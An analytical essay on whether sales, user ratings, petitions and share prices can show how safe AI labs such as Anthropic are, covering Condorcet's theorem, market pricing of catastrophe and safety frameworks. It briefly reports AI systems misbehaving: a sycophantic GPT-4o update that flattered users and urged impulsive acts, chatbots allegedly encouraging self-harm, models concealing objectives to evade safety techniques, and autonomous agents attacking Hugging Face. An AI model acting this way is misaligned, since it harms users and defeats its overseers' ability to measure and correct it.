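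The Chatbot Arena result is especially relevant to the argument from success because the site's users choose between models much as customers choose between products. They compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some researchers had used the votes to measure alignment, meaning how well a model follows its operators' goals. Ren and colleagues found that the votes largely tracked capability and the amount of computing power used in training.

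Later results are less clear, partly because AI models now act as agents that use tools and carry out tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. The three benchmarks with enough results ranked the same 18 models quite differently. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, the link to capability depended on the scoring method. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

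A buyer who picked the safest model would get a different one depending on the test. Of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, the safest was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell harmful records of agent behaviour from harmless ones, it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records, the lowest figure of any model. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so a weak model may score as safe because it is unable to finish the task.

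Other recent reviews agree that more capable models aren't automatically safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than general improvement would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence that more capable models are in some ways easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It also finds that benchmarks rarely weight failures by severity, so customers can't tell from an average score whether a model made many small mistakes or a few terrible ones.

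### The update that users liked

Users can reward a model for becoming less safe, as they did with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and, by OpenAI's account, also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

Users' own approval was probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

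The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and user trial, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically flagged flattery, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

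Users liked the model partly because of its flaw, so a higher approval score was evidence for the flaw rather than against it. The few testers who felt uneasy were better informed, although they couldn't quantify their concern.

Users were also the ones who complained. Comparing notes in public lets people see a pattern across many answers, while a thumbs-up is a reaction to just one. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

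### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Markets and courts can still punish a company for harm. Character.AI, which let people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023. The following year, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, alleging that the bots had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company agreed to settle five of the cases in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

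Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't clearly show that the market punished an unsafe product, because the company's finances were bad in any case. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive partly blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, so even its best month wouldn't have covered an average month's computing in 2026.

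The lawsuits may also have hurt revenue indirectly. After they began, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its bots, which presumably made it less attractive to some of its most enthusiastic users. It was also competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, whose makers could absorb losses for much longer. We can't tell from the bankruptcy how much each factor mattered, or whether a safer Character.AI would have survived.

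Users don't seem to have done much to punish the company. The pressure came mainly from bereaved families, their lawyers and public officials. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the product had more than 20 million monthly users. They also alleged that the company had marketed it as harmless entertainment while knowing that it posed serious safety risks.

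Those families could act because they knew who had died and which product to blame, and because there was still a company to sue. After a catastrophe, any of these conditions might be missing. Investigators might never trace an engineered disease to a chatbot that gave someone advice two years earlier. Even if they did, a company with Character.AI's assets, between $50 million and $100 million, could pay for only a small fraction of the damage.

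### A thousand voters

People can express approval without buying anything, so public approval avoids part of the externality problem that affects sales. Someone answering a poll has no reason to prefer a cheap, dangerous model. There is also a mathematical reason to trust large groups.

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of n voters (with n odd) is right is:

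P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right about 74% of the time, and with 10,001 such voters this rises to about 98%.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right just 26% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that percentage further.

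A poll on whether a lab is safe is informative only if people can judge that question better than chance, and they may have no way to do so when the risk is a catastrophe. Suppose 70% of people approve of any lab whose chatbot is polite and useful, however well or badly the lab guards against disaster. Each person is then right with probability 0.7 if the lab's strategy is sound and 0.3 if it is mistaken. A majority of 1,001 people will almost certainly approve, and is equally likely to do so in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Polling a million people would make majority approval even more certain, but the ratio would still be 1.

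The theorem also requires the voters to be independent. If everyone repeats the verdict of one news outlet that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many voters there are. With three such outlets, each with about the same number of readers, the 1,001 voters do no better than the three voters above. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two voters' answers lowers the majority's accuracy from 74% to roughly 58%.

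Without these limits, the theorem would have absurd consequences. Suppose 601 people in a poll call a lab safe and 400 call it unsafe. If each was independently right 51% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be (0.51/0.49)^201, or about 3,100. Hardly anyone would accept a 60–40 poll as near-proof that a lab was safe, because most of the 1,001 people will have learned about the lab from the same few sources.

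The margin of error that pollsters publish, roughly three percentage points for a sample of about 1,000 people, measures how closely the sample matches the opinion of the whole population, not whether that opinion is correct.

People may also approve of a lab for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public positions could bring political backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company is in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and President Trump attacked Dario Amodei online in September 2026. If people start or stop using Claude because of such disputes, the number of users will partly reflect their opinion of the president. A rise in downloads after a political dispute would then be no better evidence of safety than a fall.

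### What signatures can show

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The signers accuse the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using its safety image to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

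The statement's website names more than 90 signers, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers rarely agree about AI. Some want to stop its development, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed it up. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the safetywashing study, said they "disagree on almost everything".

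That variety makes the statement somewhat stronger evidence than 90 signatures from one movement, since the signers are less likely to share the same biases. But these aren't 90 independent judgments, because all the signers endorsed one text from one organiser and most presumably relied on the same public information. Three of them work for the Future of Life Institute, three lead or founded parts of the campaign group PauseAI, and two are from the group ControlAI.

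The signers may not all mean the same thing. The phrase about lobbying for self-serving regulation can appeal both to people who think Anthropic wants too much regulation and to those who think it wants too little. The Center for AI Safety accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills, a complaint that opponents of such bills are unlikely to share. So we can't infer from a signature how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is.

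A list of signatures also doesn't show what share of qualified people agree with the statement. If there are 10,000 such people in the world, an organiser could find 90 signers whether 1% of them agreed or almost all did. The list leaves out people who disagreed, as well as people who agreed but disliked the wording. Similarly, the more than 300,000 business customers that Anthropic reported in 2025 don't include anyone who considered Claude and chose something else.

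The signers' expertise matters too. A Fields Medal is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it doesn't make someone better than chance at judging safeguards against bioweapons. Several signers, such as Nate Soares and Stephen Casper, study AI safety, so their views deserve more weight. Even so, a petition isn't a poll of safety researchers. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed", but Adler's acquaintances aren't a random sample either.

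The statement also doesn't rank the labs, so someone could sign it and still think every other frontier lab is more dangerous than Anthropic. Its introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as racing towards superintelligence too, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company.

The signatures can show that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond any one camp, which would be useful against a claim that all experts approve of the company. The charges are more informative than the number of people behind them. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's safety policy to see whether the company weakened its pledges, and the answer would be the same if only one person had signed.

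## What share prices say about catastrophe

Unlike most people who sign a petition or answer a poll, investors can lose a lot by being wrong, so they have a reason to look into things that customers never check. A fund considering a billion-dollar investment in a lab can pay people to read the whole prospectus, talk to former employees and test the models. If anyone outside the labs can tell how safe they are and reward them for it, investors should be able to.

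### How prices gather knowledge

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. Financial economists later developed the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices reflect the available information about a company.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and an analyst discovers a fault that will cost the company $10 a share. The analyst can sell the shares short, which means borrowing some, selling them for $100, and buying them back for $90 once the news is out. Selling pushes the price down, and the analyst can profit from selling more until it reaches about $90. The price then reflects the fault, even though only the analyst knew about it.

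On this view, a high share price for a lab means that many well-paid people have looked for expensive problems and found none. The hypothesis is more plausible for public information than for what only insiders know.

### The Challenger accident

The best-known example is the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed that day's trading. The Shuttle broke apart at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. By 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, because so many people wanted to sell. Shares in the other three main contractors fell by 5% to 9% within half an hour, but then recovered much of the loss.

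| Company | Work on the Shuttle | Share of sales from NASA | Share price change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | −11.9% |
| Rockwell International | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −2.5% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −3.3% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −2.1% |

The next day's New York Times reported that nobody had any ideas yet about the cause. The official commission took more than four months to conclude that the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had failed.

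Information Transfer Economics (2016), a sceptical blog, suggests that Morton Thiokol's shares may have fallen furthest simply because the company depended most on NASA. Maloney and Mulherin had already calculated that its greater dependence would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. Luck is harder to rule out, because investors guessing at random among the four companies would have picked the right one a quarter of the time. Maloney and Mulherin couldn't discover how the information reached the market. They found no record of Morton Thiokol's managers selling shares that day, although junior engineers could have sold without reporting it.

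The size of the fall was also about right. It took $200 million off the company's value, and Maloney and Mulherin's rough estimate of its later losses is about $207 million. That includes $150 million in lost profit on a future contract, $40 million in forgone profit on repairs, a $10 million payment to NASA, and only $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families. Investors had made a good forecast of what the accident would cost Morton Thiokol, which is different from how much harm it did.

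However, the share price did not reflect the danger beforehand. NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982, and three months before the accident Morton Thiokol asked a meeting of engineers for help with them. Its engineers recommended postponing the launch that morning. Yet over the previous three months its shares had risen by an average of 0.21% a day, faster than those of the other three contractors. The day before the accident, a financial newspaper reported that analysts at the investment bank Kidder Peabody were quite bullish on the company.

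Even investors who knew everything the engineers knew might not have changed the price much. If the risk was about 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers thought, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in ten flights was about 10%. If a loss would take 12% off Morton Thiokol's shares, that risk should lower the price by only a little over 1%, and the shares often moved more than that in a day. So nobody could have worked out from the share price whether investors believed the engineers or NASA's far more optimistic managers.

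After the Challenger accident, investors only had to work out which of four companies was probably responsible. They might identify the responsible company equally well after an AI catastrophe, if stock markets were still operating. Judging a safety strategy in advance requires knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and the Challenger study doesn't show that investors can estimate that.

### Harm that owners don't pay for

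Investors could estimate the risk of catastrophe accurately and still leave most of the harm out of the share price. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company owes its victims more than it owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. The owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 1% of the lab's value.

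In a 1986 article, the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. In the example, a safeguard that removed the risk would cost $30 billion and save society $100 billion. But it would leave the owners $20 billion worse off, so well-informed investors should mark the shares down by 2% if the lab adopted it.

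The same investors could reward the lab for becoming more dangerous. Suppose releasing models sooner would create the 1% risk but add $50 billion to the lab's value. The owners would gain about $40 billion overall, so the shares should rise by about 4%. Society as a whole would lose about $50 billion, leaving aside any benefit to customers. Similar incentives may help explain why the banks with the best share returns in 2006 did worst in the financial crisis.

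Insurance can sometimes cover harm that exceeds a firm's assets. But Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The risk of a $10 trillion disaster won't lower a lab's share price by anything like the full cost to society, even though most large investors also own shares in many other companies that the disaster would hurt. These investors have a reason to want labs to be careful, and they might vote for safer policies or press the directors to adopt them. But if one of them sells its shares in a dangerous lab, the disaster is no less likely and its other investments are no safer. The price may fall by somewhat more than 1%, because people especially dislike investments that become worthless when they are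 losing money elsewhere.

Share prices should be more informative about harms that a lab can afford to pay for. If a trillion-dollar lab has a 5% chance of a data breach that would cost it $20 billion, its owners bear the whole expected cost of $1 billion. Investors therefore have good reason to find out how well it protects data. But that is only 0.1% of the lab's value, which would be very hard to detect in the share price.

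### A bet nobody could collect

Human extinction is an even harder case. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone can sell a lab's shares short, but they won't be alive to collect any profit if they are right, and they will probably lose money if they are wrong. So even people with excellent evidence that extinction is likely can't expect to profit from short selling.

The effect on prices follows from a point made by Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. They assume that investors place no value on payments that arrive after humanity is extinct. Suppose a lab's share and a government bond will both pay out in ten years. If humanity survives, investors value the share's payout at S dollars and the bond's at B dollars in today's money. If q is the chance of extinction before then, the ratio of the two prices is:

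((1 − q) × S) / ((1 − q) × B) = S / B

The chance of extinction, q, cancels out when investors compare the share with the bond. If S is $150 and B is $100, a rise in q from zero to 25% lowers both prices by a quarter. The share is still worth one and a half times as much as the bond, so investors have no new reason to prefer one over the other.

Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. An investor could agree with him and still think Anthropic's shares were cheap, because the company may be enormously profitable if humanity survives, and no other investment would do better if it doesn't. A high share price is therefore compatible with a high risk of extinction, even if investors are rational and well informed.

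The cancellation isn't perfect, because news about extinction can also change the profits investors expect from the lab if humanity survives. For instance, news that AI is advancing unexpectedly fast might raise investors' estimates of both the chance of extinction and those profits. The lab's shares might then rise relative to bonds even though extinction seemed more likely.

### Reading the danger from interest rates

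Extinction risk cancels out when investors choose between a share and a bond, but it should affect how much they save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to look for signs of AI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People have little reason to save for twenty years from now if they expect to be dead by then, or if they expect AI to make them very rich, because extra money would then be worth less to them. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to persuade people to lend.

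A standard textbook formula gives the real interest rate as approximately:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ is how much people prefer having things now rather than later, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The remaining term, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Adding a 5% annual risk of extinction raises it to 8%. Raising growth from 2% to 7% with no extinction risk also gives 8%, so we couldn't tell from a high rate alone whether investors expected a disaster or a boom.

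Chow and colleagues found support for the part about growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked government bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results using professional inflation forecasts in 89 countries. There is no comparable record for extinction, so there they rely on theory and research into how the risk of death affects saving.

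In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in an online post that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. Neither is reassuring about the labs' safety strategies. According to the theory, rates should have been high if investors had expected AI to be both powerful and safe.

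Several economists doubt that rates respond this way:

- Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so its effect on rates is unclear.
- Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that rates could rise to between 10% and 16% for another reason. If wealthy households will control most of the AI labour, everyone will compete to save beforehand, and borrowers will have to pay more to attract lenders who want to build up their wealth.
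- Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) relays a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

People also may not behave as the theory assumes. Someone who expects a disaster may keep saving, because their savings will matter only if the disaster doesn't happen.

The most direct evidence comes from a July 2026 version of a paper by Andrews and Farboodi, which examined US government bonds around 30 dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term interest rates fell, in some cases by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for weeks. Rates should have risen if investors thought that better AI meant either extinction or rapid growth. The falls were concentrated around the 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted dates for general AI earlier.

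The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Andrews and Farboodi tested many bonds, which makes chance patterns more likely. After they corrected for this, the fall over the 15 trading days on either side of a release was significant at the 5% level by one method and at the 10% level by another. Over 30 days on either side, it was not significant by either method. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) looked at releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that rates typically rose by about 0.1 points. When the paper combined both kinds of release, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

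It's also unclear what the fall means. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release could have lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. That isn't necessarily good news about safety, because their extreme outcomes include both human extinction and a world so rich that extra money is worthless. Alternatively, investors may have expected slightly slower growth in consumption.

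The first explanation has another problem. If all 30 effects had lasted, they would have added up to almost 3 percentage points a year. Unless other news kept pushing the chance of an extreme outcome back up, investors must have initially put that chance at 3% or more a year, or about 60% over 30 years. This is hard to reconcile with how low long-term rates were in January 2023.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI might improve the outlook for the government's finances and make its bonds seem safer, which would push rates down without any change in the risk of extinction. Howard Kung and James Paron, among other economists, have developed this idea, and The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* describes their joint work. Wealthy people might also save much of what they earn from AI, which would increase demand for safe bonds.

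Economists haven't settled the question. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that policymakers at the US Federal Reserve have debated what AI will do to interest rates. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin discusses why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth aren't yet reflected in those rates.

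Even if economists could reliably use interest rates to estimate the risk of extinction, they would learn how dangerous investors think AI is overall, not which lab is responsible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all face the same long-term interest rates. Share prices do differ between labs, but the chance of extinction has little net effect on them.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*; Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By 24 November they were trading below $83. They fell to $73.85 later that week, then recovered strongly (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). On 3 December they reached $123.18 (EconoTimes, 2026,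 *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*).

| When | Price per share | What reporters mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 | US share indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 | Doubts about returns on AI spending, and turmoil at Nvidia |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 | A wider fall in technology shares, and an offer price that was probably too high |
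| Later that week, low | $73.85 | A broad fall in technology shares |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | Debate about growth, spending and proposals to slow some AI development |
| 3 December, high | $123.18 | News about AI and cryptography |

Reporters didn't blame the early fall in Anthropic's share price on safety. On 20 November, Anthropic was down about 10%, while the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were down about 6% and more than 8%. In Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), the fund manager Robert Pavlik said investors were sceptical of the market and didn't think anything was inherently wrong with Anthropic.

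The statement calling Anthropic unsafe came out the day before trading began, yet the shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have thought the charges were true but wouldn't reduce profits, so the opening price doesn't show that they had examined the charges and rejected them.

The rise to $123.18 is harder to reconcile with the view that the share price measures safety. EconoTimes reports that investors were taking into account an industry push for stronger cryptography and US agencies' assessment that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. If the news helped the shares, some investors may have seen a dangerous ability as a sign that the company's models were very capable. But the shares had already been rising for a week, so the news may have had little to do with the rise.

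Suppose the fall from $97 to $73.85 was due entirely to fear of a catastrophe that would wipe out the shareholders but leave other investments intact. A fall of 24% would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the catastrophe's probability by about 24 percentage points in less than a week. They would then have had to become much less worried within days, since the shares were back above $100 by the end of the month. Nothing in the news reports suggests that investors changed their minds like this.

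Some funds will have to buy Anthropic's shares whatever their managers think of the company or the risk of extinction, because they track a share index that includes it. Reuters cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that the company will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December.

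Share prices are also a better guide to these changes than published market values, which count shares in different ways. When Anthropic's shares were at $87.28, Reuters valued the company at $1.2 trillion based on existing shares, or about $1.6 trillion including shares it might have to issue later. The reported market value fell by 43%, from $1.75 trillion on the first day to roughly $1 trillion at the low, while the share price fell by 24%.

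Anthropic warned investors about risks to its business in a prospectus that became public more than three weeks before trading began. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages describe those risks. The prospectus says that concern about catastrophic or existential risks exists even "within our organization". It also says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

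The length of these warnings doesn't show how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is, because companies also list risks to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The share price doesn't show how likely investors think it is either. An investor could have believed all the warnings and still bought at $111.50, or dismissed them all and sold at $74 because technology shares were falling.

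## Success as a means of influencing other labs

Sales and share prices are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, but a lab may still need commercial success to help prevent one. This is a better reason to care about Anthropic's revenue, though it depends on hypothesis B, that the lab's success makes other labs safer.

Amodei's "race to the top" needs four things to be true:

1. A careful lab can succeed commercially at the frontier.
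2. Success lets it study the strongest models, hire good researchers, build better safeguards and get a hearing from governments.
3. Rivals copy its safeguards, because customers, recruits or regulators come to expect them.
4. The copying lowers the total risk by more than the extra competition raises it.

Anthropic's revenue confirms only the first of the four steps. Suppose someone thinks each step has a 70% chance of holding if the steps before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or 24%. Learning that the lab has succeeded commercially raises this to 0.7³, or 34%, which still leaves about a two-in-three chance that at least one later step fails.

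There is some evidence that success helps a lab do safety work and get others to listen. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first two and a half years of its safety policy, it reported that the policy had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost. It was less satisfied with its influence on governments. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require labs to publish safety frameworks, but safety efforts had made little progress at the US federal level.

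Commercial strength can also give a lab bargaining power without persuading anyone. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A defence official complained, "The problem for these guys is they are that good," but the Pentagon still threatened to cut the company off.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-known example of a practice that labs may have copied from one another. In these documents, a lab explains which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

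| Lab | Published its framework | Time after Anthropic | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – | The White House had obtained voluntary safety pledges from seven companies in July |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 months | Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit in early November |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months | Four days later, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
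| Meta | 3 February 2025 | About 17 months | The deadline for those frameworks, a summit in Paris, was a week away |

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have now followed Anthropic. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, sees the 17 months Meta took to do so as a sign that the race to the top isn't very fast. His larger objection is that pressure to be safer doesn't make every lab safe enough. If five labs each cut their annual risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% while a sixth stays at 3%, the total falls from about 8% to about 3.5%, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sixth lab.

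The dates also fit the rival explanation in *Two Anthropics*, that governments were pressing all the labs at once. Meta is the clearest case, because it could have followed Anthropic's example at any time in those 17 months but published its safety policy a week before a deadline it had accepted in Seoul. OpenAI had no such deadline, so its case looks more like copying. However, Britain had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit, and OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was working on one.

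Anthropic may have prompted some of the government pressure. The British government's guide to good practice, which came out five weeks after Anthropic's policy, included "responsible capability scaling". But Anthropic had developed the idea with help from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, which publicly urged other developers to adopt similar policies a week after Anthropic adopted its own. So Anthropic, METR and several governments probably all contributed, and the dates don't show how much each did.

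It is even less clear that commercial success had much to do with it. If OpenAI copied Anthropic in December 2023, it copied a company that had taken in only $41 million that year. A lab may need strong models and some credibility before its rivals will take notice, but this case doesn't show that it needs billions of dollars in sales.

Publishing a framework also costs much less than running the safeguards it describes. Anthropic says that some companies have built bioweapons filters similar to its own. Such filters are better evidence of raised standards than a published framework, because they cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions. Frameworks can matter more once they become law, but The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that the laws let companies write the standards and check their own compliance.

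### The outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are another possible case of copying, this time from the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was very successful.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development and independent auditors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises evaluators "employee-like access" |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments |
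| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for six METR staff |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside organisations |
| 3 December | The six companies accept a deadline of 31 December to hire an external auditor |

Altman's promise is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as a response to a pledge by Anthropic, and the two were worded almost identically. OpenAI also made this unusual promise on the same day as Amodei's essay, which would be an odd coincidence if Anthropic had made no difference.

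OpenAI also faced other pressures. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his promise after the news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Independent audits were then central to the accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, it linked them to the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

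OpenAI delivered a narrower arrangement than Altman had promised. Researchers told NPR that the evaluators couldn't read the company's internal messages and could speak freely only to approved employees. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. Anthropic's example may have prompted the promise, and the accord's weaker demands may have shaped how OpenAI carried it out. If so, counting only promises would overstate how much Anthropic had raised its rival's standards.

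To show that Anthropic caused the change, we would want evidence that the other explanations don't predict. OpenAI's records might show whether it was already planning embedded evaluators before September, and whether its managers worried about losing staff or customers to Anthropic. We could also compare how the other companies that signed the accord respond. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX face the same government deadline. If they hire ordinary auditors while the labs that compete most closely with Anthropic give evaluators much deeper access, Anthropic's influence would be a better explanation than the accord. If they all do the minimum, the accord would be enough to explain their behavior.

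### The commitment to pause

Copying can also lower standards. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development or deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones planned for the future into recommendations for the whole industry.

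Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that its rivals hadn't made the same commitment. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful labs would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high.

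This counts against the race to the top. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and many users considered Claude the best model available. If commercial success could get rivals to adopt the standard of pausing when necessary, it should have begun to do so by then. But Anthropic said that its rivals weren't following far enough, even though it had the most to gain from saying that they were following.

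The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without similar ones. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match it. The new one starts with a lower standard, and Anthropic adds the stricter safeguards if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. If every lab followed the new rule and none had a clear lead, they could all be willing to adopt a safeguard but never do so, because each would be waiting for another to go first.

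The new policy does include one commitment that could help a race to the top. If a competitor has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is similar, so an improvement at one lab could raise standards at both. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other labs will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

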